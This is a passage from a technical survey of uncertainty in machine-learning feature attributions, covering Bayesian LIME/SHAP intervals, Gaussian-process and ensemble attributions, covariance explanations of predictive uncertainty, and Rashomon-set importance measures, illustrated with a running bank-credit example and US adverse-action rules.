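Here $z'$ and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ have the same roles as in LIME, and the scores are the coefficients $\phi$. The deployed model $f$ always gives the same output for a given input, so $\varepsilon$ represents the part of the model's behaviour that the linear fit misses, rather than noise in the usual sense. The fit has to be closer for copies with a large weight. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP differ only in these weights, which they take from LIME and KernelSHAP respectively.

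The prior puts the scores around zero, with a spread that depends on $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^2$ has a prior of its own. Write $Z$ for the matrix of the $z'$, $Y$ for the model's answers and $\Pi$ for the diagonal matrix of weights. For a given $\sigma^2$, the posterior is

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, Y \sim \mathcal N(\hat\phi,\ \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top \Pi Y$$

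The estimate $\hat\phi$ is a weighted least-squares fit that the prior pulls slightly towards zero. The diagonal of $V$ determines how uncertain each score is, and its entries shrink as queries are added. Each score's credible interval is the middle 95% of its distribution after averaging over the remaining uncertainty about $\sigma^2$.

The credit model is fixed, and the posterior is over the coefficients of the small linear model that approximates it.

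A user can also find out in advance how many queries a narrower interval will cost. Suppose $S$ queries have been made, with an average weight $\bar\pi$ and a weighted squared error $s^2$ between the linear fit and the model. For a 95% interval that extends no more than $h$ on either side of the score, the number of further queries is about

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/1.96)^2} - S$$

The 4 appears because a part that is switched on half the time has a variance of ¼. With invented values of $S = 200$, $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, the interval currently extends about 0.039 on either side. By the formula, reducing that to 0.02 would take about 570 more queries. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many queries in total. Slack and colleagues also use the current uncertainty to choose the next queries, which speeds up convergence.

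They tested the 95% intervals on COMPAS (criminal reoffending), German Credit, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs). Nobody knows the exact scores for a complex model, so they treated scores from many more queries as the truth and counted how often the intervals contained them. They report that the intervals were well calibrated. They also describe the explanations as highly consistent and stable, unlike those of earlier techniques, and cite user studies in support of the method.

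On the deployed-model view, these are the right tests. The "true" scores came from the same model as the intervals, so a high success rate means the procedure predicted the scores that more computation would have produced. The tests could not have revealed any problem with the choice of model.

### When a narrow interval misleads

Slack and colleagues prove that the intervals shrink towards zero width as the number of queries grows. The error term remains and converges to the misfit between the linear approximation and the model. A measure of estimation error should behave this way, but it means the intervals can become arbitrarily narrow while the sign of the score still depends on the random seed.

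Suppose the bank runs BayesSHAP on model A until the interval for the credit lines is 0.39 to 0.41. Had it deployed model B, the same number of queries might have given −0.21 to −0.19. Each interval is correct about its own model, but the two don't overlap. Slack and colleagues describe such an interval as giving a 95% chance that the feature's importance lies within the range. A statistician will ask what the feature is important to, but an applicant or a loan officer may well conclude that the bank is nearly certain that many credit lines make people default. The interval would not show any of the contradictions that Brunet and colleagues counted between near-equivalent models.

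Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, calls an explanation robust if several partly independent methods lead to it. Philosophers of science value robustness because a result from one method is wrong if any step in that method fails, whereas a result from several independent methods is wrong only if they all fail. Hancox-Li argues that if good models give different explanations, there is little reason to think that the one we choose reflects a real pattern in the world.

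Hancox-Li allows that an accurate account of the deployed model is sometimes enough, as when the bank's data scientists want to check that the model's outputs match their understanding of its mathematics. But an explanation helps them build a better model only if the patterns it describes are real. An expert who receives a single explanation will also know that other models could have produced different ones. Hancox-Li calls it "a form of miseducation" to give the same explanation to a lay person whose life the decision affects. She tends to take it as a justification, which people expect to rest on real patterns, such as a link between past and future repayment. If a hundred other explanations would have served as well, she would feel that the bank had withheld something important.

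The freedom to choose among models also creates a moral hazard. Hancox-Li cites Dong and Rudin, who found that among good models for the COMPAS data, those that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. An organisation could deploy a model that makes race look unimportant and then explain that model accurately. This is the more damaging criticism, because better attributions of the deployed model can't reveal why the organisation chose it. An auditor would have to see which other models the organisation rejected, and why.

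The usual reply is that an explanation should state its scope. Brunet and colleagues recommend telling users exactly what is being explained and how robust the explanation is. The bank could write, "These reasons describe the model that assessed you on 3 March. A retrained model might reach the same decision for different reasons." This removes the false claim and requires no extra computation. But the applicant still wouldn't know how likely retraining is to change her reasons, and the moral hazard would remain. Whether people would read such a statement correctly is an empirical question. Showing them the alternative explanations instead may not help either. Hancox-Li cites a study in which participants could explore several explanations of a model and mostly came to distrust the tool.

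### Legally required reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may list only factors scored in that system. Lenders must disclose a principal reason even when the factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. These requirements are close to a legal version of the deployed-model view, and Hancox-Li's demand for real patterns goes beyond them.

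The interpretation also affects the choice between observational and interventional Shapley values. Observational values can give credit to a factor that the model never received, as they did with body mass index, so a lender that drew its reasons from them could list something its system did not score. Interventional values avoid this, and they resemble one of the two selection methods that the CFPB describes. That method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, while the other compares her with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The CFPB accepts either method, as well as any other that gives substantially similar results, so the law doesn't require a unique answer even for a fixed model.

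The notice doesn't need much detail. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help, and the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. But the notice can still change if a factor's attribution changes sign. Under model A, the bank could list both debt and credit lines. Under model B, the credit lines helped her, so the bank could list only debt. On a plain reading of the rule, each notice would be accurate for its own model, whether or not the other model existed.

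Estimation error, by contrast, can make a notice wrong. If the intervals for the fourth and fifth reasons overlap, the bank may list the wrong one, and more queries would show which belongs. The bank should also fix its reference group in advance, since Hwang and colleagues found that a new background sample alone could change the top feature. It could not easily argue that its model is too hard to explain. The CFPB explicitly rejected that excuse in a 2022 circular, as the law firm Krieg DeVault recounts. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but its official interpretation of the rule still requires specific and accurate reasons.

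So the law probably requires an accurate attribution of the deployed model, with its estimation error under control. It is less clear that such an attribution achieves the law's purpose. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, where the hope is that consumers will benefit from learning, for example, that their finances are already over-extended. Someone who learns this may act on it.

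Suppose our applicant reads that her credit lines counted against her, closes enough of them to reach the average, and applies again. If the bank still uses model A, her risk falls from 1.6 to 1.2. If it has retrained and now uses model B, her risk rises to 1.8. Following the advice has left her with heavy debt and few credit lines, a combination that was absent from the records and on which the two models disagree. Brunet and colleagues warn that, without some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use, explanations may be of little value to the people who receive them, or even harm them. A bank that offers its reasons as advice would have to either promise to judge her next application with the same model or find out whether its other good models would give the same advice.

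## The view that attributions should carry the model's uncertainty

An applicant who closes credit lines because of her attribution is assuming that the bank's next model will resemble its last one. The bank can estimate how safe that assumption is, because models other than the one it deployed also fit its records. An attribution depends on the model, so if the bank is unsure which model is right, it is also unsure of the attribution. On this view, the bank should report a distribution of scores. If it considered models A and B equally likely, it would report that her credit lines contribute either 0.4 or −0.2, with even odds, to a risk of 1.6.

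The distribution represents uncertainty about which model describes borrowers correctly, not about which model the bank ran. It therefore suits the purpose that Marx and colleagues call scientific inquiry. It also matters to an applicant who plans to act on the explanation.

### Linear regression

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start with Bayesian linear regression, where the distribution has an exact formula. The model predicts $w^\top x$, and outcomes scatter around the prediction with variance $\sigma^2$. Relative to a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $R_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. A Gaussian prior on the weights with covariance $\Gamma_0$ leads to a Gaussian posterior with some mean $\mu$ and covariance

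$$\Gamma = \Big(\Gamma_0^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X\Big)^{-1}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Multiplying a Gaussian quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

$$R_i \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_i(x_i - x'_i),\ \Gamma_{ii}(x_i - x'_i)^2\big)$$

Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99, 100 records, a noise variance of 1 and a prior too broad to have any effect. The posterior covariance is then

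$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5025 & -0.4975 \\ -0.4975 & 0.5025 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose both weights have a posterior mean of 0.3. For someone at $(1, 1)$, with the average person as the baseline, each feature scores 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the prediction is 0.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.10. A bank could be practically certain that her risk is above average and still see a 34% chance that her credit lines lower it.

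Under the formula, the spread also grows with distance from the baseline. At the baseline, every score is zero with no uncertainty, however little the bank knows about the weights. At $(2, 2)$, the scores are 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.42. Both numbers have doubled, so the probability of a negative score is still 34%. In a linear model, then, wide error bars on an unusual applicant's scores don't mean that the direction of the effect is less certain for her than for anyone else.

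The prior affects the scores more than the prediction. If we give each weight a standard normal prior instead of a very broad one, the variance of each score at $(1, 1)$ falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the probability of a negative score falls from 34% to 28%. The standard deviation of the prediction stays at 0.10. The 100 records contain a lot of information about the sum of the two weights, but no more about their difference than this prior does. A bank that reports such a distribution should say which prior it used, because readers could not work that out by checking the predictions.

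### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior on functions instead of weights. It has a mean function $m(x)$ and a covariance function, or kernel, $k(u, v)$, which measures how strongly the outputs at inputs $u$ and $v$ vary together. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on the training data gives another Gaussian process, the posterior.

Integrated gradients fit this setting well. To compute one, we differentiate the function, evaluate the derivative along the path from the baseline, integrate, and multiply by the distance. Each step is linear and turns Gaussian quantities into Gaussian quantities. Butler and colleagues prove that the attribution is therefore a Gaussian process as well, provided that $m$ is once and $k$ twice continuously differentiable. With $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the path, its mean is the integrated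 gradient of $m$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R_i(x)] = (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 k(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_i}\bigg|_{u=\gamma(\alpha),\ v=\gamma(\beta)} d\alpha\, d\beta$$

The double integral is the average covariance between the slopes at two points on the path. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the integral equals $\Gamma_{ii}$ and we recover the earlier formula. If the slopes at distant points are nearly unrelated, errors in them partly cancel and the variance grows more slowly than the squared distance.

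Butler and colleagues solved the integrals exactly for the squared exponential kernel, a common default under which nearby inputs have similar outputs. With this kernel, the bank could compute the mean and variance of every score without drawing any models. On wine quality data, the usual approximation of the integral by a sum converged to the exact result as they added steps. They also tried an approximation of the process itself that needs less computation and represents the kernel by random waves. It often gave biased attributions, though the bias appeared to shrink as they added waves. Approximations matter because exact Gaussian processes scale poorly to large training sets, and a bank may have millions of records.

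The medical example uses 30 measurements from images of breast tissue to predict how long a patient will remain free of disease, with the average patient as the baseline. Larger attribution scores had wider error bars, and only a few measurements received substantial scores. This is because the kernel has a separate length scale for each feature, and a feature with a long length scale has little effect on the predictions. The variance formula treats these length scales as fixed, so if two measurements are nearly interchangeable and the fit happens to favour one, the error bars don't include the uncertainty about that choice.

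### Drawing models and attributing each one

Neural networks have no such formula, so one samples. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, observe that an attribution is a fixed function of the weights, so any distribution over the weights induces a distribution over attributions. This leads to a procedure that works with any attribution method:

1. Draw $K$ models from an approximate posterior, or train an ensemble of $K$ models.
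2. Compute the attribution $R_{im}$ of every feature $i$ under every model $m$, for the same input and the same output.
3. For each feature, report the mean, the spread and the share of models that agree with the sign of the mean:

$$\bar R_i = \frac1K\sum_m R_{im}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac1K\sum_m (R_{im} - \bar R_i)^2, \qquad q_i = \frac1K\,\#\{m : R_{im}\bar R_i > 0\}$$

The baseline and any background records must also stay the same across models. Otherwise the spread includes estimation error, which Hwang and colleagues found could exceed the effect of retraining.

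The computation required is proportional to $K$. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for a stable but coarse estimate of the uncertainty. With integrated gradients at 20 to 300 steps, that means 2,000 to 30,000 gradient evaluations for one explanation. An ensemble also requires training every member, which is why many people stop at five. Five is a small number for judging a feature's sign, because if 34% of the plausible models give the feature a negative score, five models drawn at random will still all agree on its sign about 13% of the time.

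The result also depends on where the models come from. Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation both produce variants of one trained network. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian distribution on the trained weights and makes it narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. It can start from a model already in use. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies it to a network that recognises disturbances in electrical power signals. Three networks drawn from the approximation all classified one signal correctly, with comparable accuracy and predictive entropy, but their explanations differed markedly. A bank could run this check on its deployed model without retraining, but would learn only about models close to that one.

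Ensemble members start from different weights and can end up far apart, but they are not drawn from an explicit posterior. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an ensemble as a sample from the distribution that randomised training produces. If 66 of 100 retrained networks score the credit lines as raising risk, about 66% of training runs would do so. Reading this as a 66% probability that the true relationship has that sign also requires assuming that training finds models in proportion to their plausibility.

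### Union and intersection maps

Bykov and colleagues take percentiles of each pixel's scores across the sampled models and draw them as ordinary heatmaps, which are easier to take in than a mean and a standard deviation for each of several thousand pixels. The 95th percentile gives the union map, in which a pixel stands out if even a small share of the models score it highly. The 5th percentile gives the intersection map, in which a pixel has a positive score only if about 95% of the models give it one. A third map, UAI⁺, uses the share of models whose score for the pixel passes a small positive threshold.

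In the two-feature regression, the 5th and 95th percentiles of each score at $(1, 1)$ are −0.87 and 1.47, so the intersection lists neither feature as raising the risk, and the union lists both. Percentiles do not preserve completeness. The two union scores add up to 2.93, although the prediction is only 0.6 above the baseline. One can therefore read them as bounds on single features but not as a division of the output.

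To test the maps, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs and trained networks to name the digit. Since the background carries no information about the digit, a good map should highlight the digit itself. They sampled 100 models in each of three ways and explained 10,000 test images with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs. The AUC measures how well a map ranks the digit's pixels above the background, where 0.5 is chance level. Mass accuracy is the share of the positive scores that falls on the digit. The single-network row gives results for one network with average weights, which does not exist for an ensemble.

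| Map | Ensemble, AUC | Ensemble, mass | Laplace, AUC | Laplace, mass | Dropout, AUC | Dropout, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Single network | – | – | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
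| UAI⁺ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union shows everything the models have learned about the digit, while the intersection shows less but is more trustworthy. The claim about the intersection holds for the ensemble and for dropout. Under the Laplace approximation, however, the intersection's mass accuracy was worse than the single network's, with a standard deviation of 0.41 across images. Scores of 1 for 78% of the images and 0 for the rest would give almost exactly this result. So in about a fifth of the images, probably no pixel kept a positive score, and in the others, the pixels that did probably all lay on the digit.

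The union's high AUC is less impressive than it looks. In all three columns the AUCs of the union and the intersection add up to about 1, and the mean map's AUC is near chance. We would expect this pattern if scores on the digit were large but of either sign, while scores on the background were close to zero. A high percentile would then rank the digit highest and a low percentile would rank it lowest, because its scores are more spread out. A map of the absolute size of one network's scores might locate the digit as well, but the comparison does not include one.

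In a second test, Bykov and colleagues trained a network with dropout to detect cancer in patches of lung tissue from 200 cases, and compared its maps with cancer cells that experts had marked. The AUC rose steadily with the percentile, from 0.60 at the 1st to 0.68 at the 50th and 0.72 at the 99th. The ordinary explanation scored 0.65. Scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.17. Bykov and colleagues suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the worst error, and low ones for pointing a pathologist to the areas where cancer is most likely.

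The intersection map can also help show whether a model relies on a feature consistently or the feature merely appears in one explanation. An earlier study had found an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on the same image collection and found the watermark in its 5th-percentile map, so about 95% of their samples relied on it. Because these samples were variants of a single trained network, they show that the watermark's role does not depend on fine details of that network's weights, but they are weaker evidence of what a network trained from scratch would use.

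### Grouping the explanations

Percentiles taken one pixel at a time can't show whether the models fall into distinct groups, so Bykov and colleagues cluster the sampled explanations of a single image. They shrink each map by averaging neighbouring pixels, link it to the maps most similar to it, and use the structure of the resulting network to choose the number of groups. The average map of a group shows one strategy, and the group's size shows how common that strategy is among the samples.

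For a picture of trousers and a network with dropout, they obtained seven clusters with visibly different average maps. These may not be seven separate strategies, because a clustering algorithm can also cut a continuous range into seven pieces. For example, the posterior of the regression above has a single peak, yet about a third of its models score both features positively at $(1, 1)$, about a third score only the first positively, and about a third only the second. A bank could describe these as three strategies, although nothing in the posterior separates them.

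### Uncertainty of an attribution and attribution of uncertainty

So far we have discussed how uncertain a feature's score is, which gives error bars on an explanation of the risk estimate. Researchers also study a similar-sounding problem, how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of the prediction. Their attributions explain that uncertainty instead of the risk estimate.

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) divides all of the entropy or mutual information computed from an ensemble among the pixels of an image, to find the regions that cause the uncertainty. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses cooperative game theory to divide the width of a conformal prediction interval, a range for the outcome calibrated on held-out data. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley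 Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same theory to divide entropy, and lists other quantities that researchers have divided this way, including prediction errors and variance under changes to the input. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) draws separate maps of where an image provides too little evidence and where its evidence conflicts. This method needs only one network, so its maps cannot show whether another network would have given a different explanation.

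The two questions can have very different answers. Models A and B give our applicant the same prediction, so there is no variance to divide among the features, yet the score for her credit lines is positive in one model and negative in the other.

### The covariance of the scores

Completeness connects the two. Under every model $m$, the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Taking the variance of both sides over the models gives

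$$\mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(x) - f_m(x')\big] = \mathrm{Var}_m\Big[\sum_i R_{im}\Big] = \sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, R_j)$$

The variance of the output relative to its baseline is the sum of all entries of the scores' covariance matrix. At $(1, 1)$ in the regression example, each score has variance 0.5025 and their covariance, which counts twice, is −0.4975, so the total is 0.01. Almost all the uncertainty in the two scores cancels because whenever one feature's score is higher under a model, the other's is lower.

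For someone at $(1, -1)$, the second score changes sign in every model and the covariance becomes +0.4975. The variances of the scores stay the same, but the variance of their sum is now 2. The two people's attributions have equally wide error bars, while their predictions have standard deviations of 0.10 and 1.41. A confident prediction can therefore have an arbitrarily uncertain attribution. But if the models differ in their output relative to the baseline, they must also differ in at least one score, because with $d$ features the variance of the sum cannot exceed $d$ times the sum of the variances.

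The left-hand side equals the usual predictive variance if all models have the same output at the baseline. Otherwise, it also reflects how much their baseline outputs vary, for instance in the predicted risk for the average applicant.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the covariance matrix of the models' feature scores to explain predictive uncertainty. The variance of an ensemble's predictions is a weighted sum of products $y_m y_{m'}$ of two models' outputs. The method attributes each product to pairs of features by multiplying one model's score for the first feature by the other model's score for the second. Summing these attributions with the same weights gives the covariance matrix. If each model's scores add up to its full output, the entries of the matrix add up to the predictive variance. The diagonal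 entries are the contributions of individual features, and the off-diagonal entries are those of pairs.

A matrix is awkward to show to a user, so they propose two ways of reducing it to one number per feature. The first keeps only the diagonal. The second also splits each pair's entry equally between its two features, which amounts to summing each row. In the regression example at $(1, 1)$, the diagonal gives each feature 0.5025, and the row sums give each 0.005. The row sums add up to exactly the predictive variance of 0.01, so they attribute the uncertainty to the features. The diagonal contains the squared error bars of the scores and adds up to about a hundred times that variance. Someone who read it as an explanation of the model's uncertainty would conclude that the two features cause a lot of uncertainty in a prediction that has hardly any. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*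 (2026) uses the diagonal to explain the model's uncertainty, while acknowledging that others usually read the same variances as uncertainty in the explanation. The two readings coincide when the scores of different features vary independently across the models.

In Bley and colleagues' tests, the diagonal nevertheless did better. They used ensembles of ten networks on seven regression datasets and replaced features one at a time, starting with those rated as contributing most to the uncertainty. A better explanation makes the ensemble's variance fall faster, which gives a smaller area under the variance curve. With LRP scores, the average area was 0.269 for the diagonal and 0.284 for the row sums. Applying LRP to the variance directly gave 0.288, sampled Shapley values 0.303 and integrated gradients 0.333. The diagonal also had the best average with Monte Carlo dropout, though it was not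 the best on every dataset.

They suggest that the entries for pairs are informative only near the original input, and replacing features soon leads away from that region. The choice of test cases may also matter. They averaged over the 100 most uncertain predictions in each dataset, where the scores presumably cancelled least. An applicant like ours, whose prediction is certain but whose attribution is not, would rarely be among those 100.

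Developers can use covariance explanations to decide which data to collect. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, leaving out every picture with eyeglasses. On test pictures with eyeglasses, the diagonal of the covariance matrix attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. After further training on the omitted pictures, that share fell, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. An experiment with hats gave similar results. The researchers examined the 100 pictures whose uncertainty had fallen most. This selection guaranteed a drop in uncertainty, but not that the drop would be on the glasses.

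Pairs of features can suggest what a model's uncertainty depends on, as in a study of German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, the matrix linked high renewable production with low demand around midnight. Bley and colleagues therefore suspected that uncertainty depends on demand minus renewable production, which is the demand left for other power stations. Over the whole month, the ensemble's variance was indeed higher when this difference was low. They used the variance as a proxy for price volatility, but it may also have been high because such hours were rare in the training data. In the bank example, a large positive entry for debt and credit lines would mean that an applicant's combination of the two is unlike those in the records, and a large negative entry would mean that it is typical.

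### What a mean attribution describes

A common objection to reporting the mean attribution is that it can show a strategy no single model uses. Suppose half of a bank's models have weights of −0.4 and 1.0 on two features, and the other half have 1.0 and −0.4. At $(1, 1)$ the mean attribution is 0.3 for each feature, but every model attributes −0.4 to one feature and 1.0 to the other. Bykov and colleagues themselves warn that the mean can lose information about how the models differ.

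They also prove a result that answers much of the objection. Write $T[f]$ for the attribution of a function $f$. If $T$ is linear in the function, then

$$\frac1K\sum_m T[f_m] = T\Big[\frac1K\sum_m f_m\Big]$$

The mean of the attributions is the attribution of the averaged model. In the example, the averaged model is $0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2$, which does treat both features alike. It is also a reasonable model, because with squared loss, the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average loss of the members. The theorem also saves memory, because the networks can be explained one at a time, while explaining the averaged model directly would mean holding them all in memory at once.

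Bykov and colleagues show that the result covers input gradients, integrated gradients and the simplest version of LRP on networks with piecewise linear units, except at isolated kinks. Shapley values with fixed background records are also linear in the model. LIME is linear only if we run every model on the same altered copies of the input and do not let the fit select features. Taking absolute values, dropping negative scores or rescaling each map to the same maximum before averaging breaks the equality. We must also attribute the same output that the ensemble averages. Deep ensembles usually average probabilities, so if we attribute the score that each network computes before converting it to a probability, the mean attribution explains the average score, which the ensemble does not use.

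Input gradients are linear in the model but not complete, meaning they do not add up to the output. The theorem about means therefore applies to them, but the covariance identity, which also requires completeness, does not. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear and complete, so both results apply to them.

Whether the bank should report a mean attribution therefore depends on what it deploys. If it decides with one network, the mean describes a decision the bank never made, and the score from that network should appear beside the distribution. If it decides with the average of models A and B, the deployed model is $0.75d + 0.05c$. Our applicant's debt then scores 1.5 and her credit lines 0.1, and these scores are accurate even by the standard of those who would explain only the deployed model. The standard deviation of the credit-line score is 0.3. The bank could tell her that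 her credit lines raised her risk slightly overall but lowered it in one of its two models.

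## The view that only what good models agree on should be reported

The averaged model's score of 0.1 for our applicant's credit lines depends on giving models A and B equal weight. Giving A 80% of the weight would raise the score to 0.28, and giving B 80% would lower it to −0.08. The weights come from the prior or, in an ensemble, from how often training happens to produce each kind of model, which has little to do with borrowers. The bank can't use its records to determine which weights are right.

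Some researchers would therefore drop the weights and report only what holds in every good model, since those claims hold under any weighting. Debt scores 1.2 under model A and 1.8 under model B, so the bank could tell the applicant that her debt raised her risk and mattered more than her credit lines. It would not tell her whether the credit lines raised or lowered her risk.

### Model class reliance

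Researchers applied this idea to global importance before they applied it to single inputs. They worried that, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) puts the problem, people who each study one model can reach conflicting conclusions from identical data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a single model $f$ and scramble feature $j$, giving each person the value of someone else drawn at random. The feature keeps its distribution but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Model reliance is the ratio of the two expected losses:

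$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with feature } j \text{ scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f}$$

A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal R_\epsilon} \mathrm{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal R_\epsilon} \mathrm{MR}_j(f)\Big]$$

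For linear models with squared loss, one can work out the range by hand. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give a formula for the amount that scrambling adds to the loss. With two standardised features, weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, correlation $r$ and covariance $c$ between the first feature and the outcome, scrambling the first feature adds

$$2\theta_1(c - r\theta_2)$$

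Take the earlier example with a standardised outcome, best weights of 0.3 and 0.3, and a tolerance of 0.01. At $r = 0.99$ the covariance is 0.597 and the best model's loss is 0.642. Scrambling the first feature adds $2 \times 0.3 \times (0.597 - 0.297) = 0.18$, so the best model's reliance is $0.822/0.642 = 1.28$. The model with weights 1.0 and −0.4 has almost the same loss, 0.652, but scrambling adds 1.99 and its reliance is 4.05. A model with weights 0 and 0.6 is also in the set and doesn't use the first feature at all. Searching the whole set for the extremes gives these ranges:

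| Correlation $r$ | Best model | Least reliance | Greatest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 4.09 |

The best model's reliance hardly changes from row to row, so it can't be used to judge how wide the range is. Reliance also doesn't indicate whether a feature's weight is positive or negative. The model with weights −0.4 and 1.0, for example, has a reliance of positive 1.48 on the first feature, even though that feature's weight is negative. Model class reliance therefore can't detect the reversals that matter to our applicant.

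This approach is most useful when someone wants to know the most or the least that a model could depend on a feature. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial model of reoffending risk whose formula is secret. They fitted flexible models to its scores and computed the range of how much a good model could rely on race and sex. That range includes COMPAS's own reliance if their class of models contains a good model that relies on these features to the same degree, even if the class does not contain COMPAS itself. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores.

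### Clouds and distributions of importance

A separate range for each feature can suggest combinations that no good model has. At $r = 0.99$, either feature's reliance can be as low as 1, which might lead a reader to think that neither feature is needed. But the model that ignores the first feature has a reliance of 2.11 on the second. Dong and Rudin therefore keep the reliances of each model together. Their variable importance cloud is the set of vectors

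$$\{(\mathrm{MR}_1(f), \dots, \mathrm{MR}_p(f)) : f \in \mathcal R_\epsilon\}$$

with one point for each good model. Since nobody can look at a cloud in twenty dimensions, they draw it for two features at a time. If the drawing slopes downwards, models that rely more on one feature rely less on the other, as happened with race and criminal history in their COMPAS models. For linear models with uncorrelated features the cloud is an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the features. Correlation bends and tilts it. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, build a similar cloud from Shapley values.

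Both methods treat the Rashomon set as known, although a slightly different sample of records can give a very different set. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one artificial dataset of 124 records and found every good decision tree for each. The number of good trees per sample varied from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured importance as the increase in loss rather than the ratio, so 0 means no reliance. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that good models can do without the feature, but from the second that they all need it.

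Their remedy is to combine the samples. For each bootstrap dataset $D_b$, they find the Rashomon set and the share of its models in which feature $j$ has importance $I_j$ of at most $k$. The average of these shares is the Rashomon importance distribution:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = E_{D_b}\!\left[\frac{\#\{f \in \mathcal R_\epsilon(D_b) : I_j(f, D_b) \le k\}}{\#\,\mathcal R_\epsilon(D_b)}\right]$$

Every bootstrap dataset counts equally, however many good models it has. If 9 of 10 good models rely on a feature in one dataset and 1,000 of 10,000 do in another, the average share is 50%, whereas pooling all the models would give about 10%.

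Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four artificial processes whose true relationships they knew. They built an interval for each feature's importance from one training set and checked it against the importance under the true process in 500 new datasets. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while every competing method had at least one feature whose true value it almost always missed. Their intervals also varied less between datasets. On the processes with noise, the median overlap between intervals from independent datasets was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and the importance cloud.

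Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict how actively HIV is expressed in infected human cells, using 14,614 cells and 738 bootstrap samples. LINC00486 ranked first, with 78.4% of its importance distribution above zero. No earlier study had linked it to HIV, though it can enhance infection by another virus through a pathway that also regulates HIV. Model class reliance would have missed the gene, because the range it gives included zero in 96.2% of the samples. They treat their result as strong evidence that good models need this gene. But about a fifth of the distribution lies at or below zero, so good models without it are common. Good models therefore don't agree on the gene, but the result is still a good reason to study it in a laboratory, which was the purpose of the analysis.

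The gain in stability comes from reintroducing weights on the models. Each good model in a sample counts once, or good models count in proportion to their volume in parameter space when the parameters are continuous, and this weighting acts as a prior. If a bank added a near-copy of the debt column to its records, many more good trees would split on debt or its copy, and the distribution for every other feature would shift.

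The proof that the distribution converges to the true importance also assumes that models close to the truth in loss are close to it in importance. This holds for the linear example in the limit. But at $r = 0.99$, if the best model is the truth, a model whose loss is only 1.5% higher can have a reliance of 4.05 instead of 1.28.

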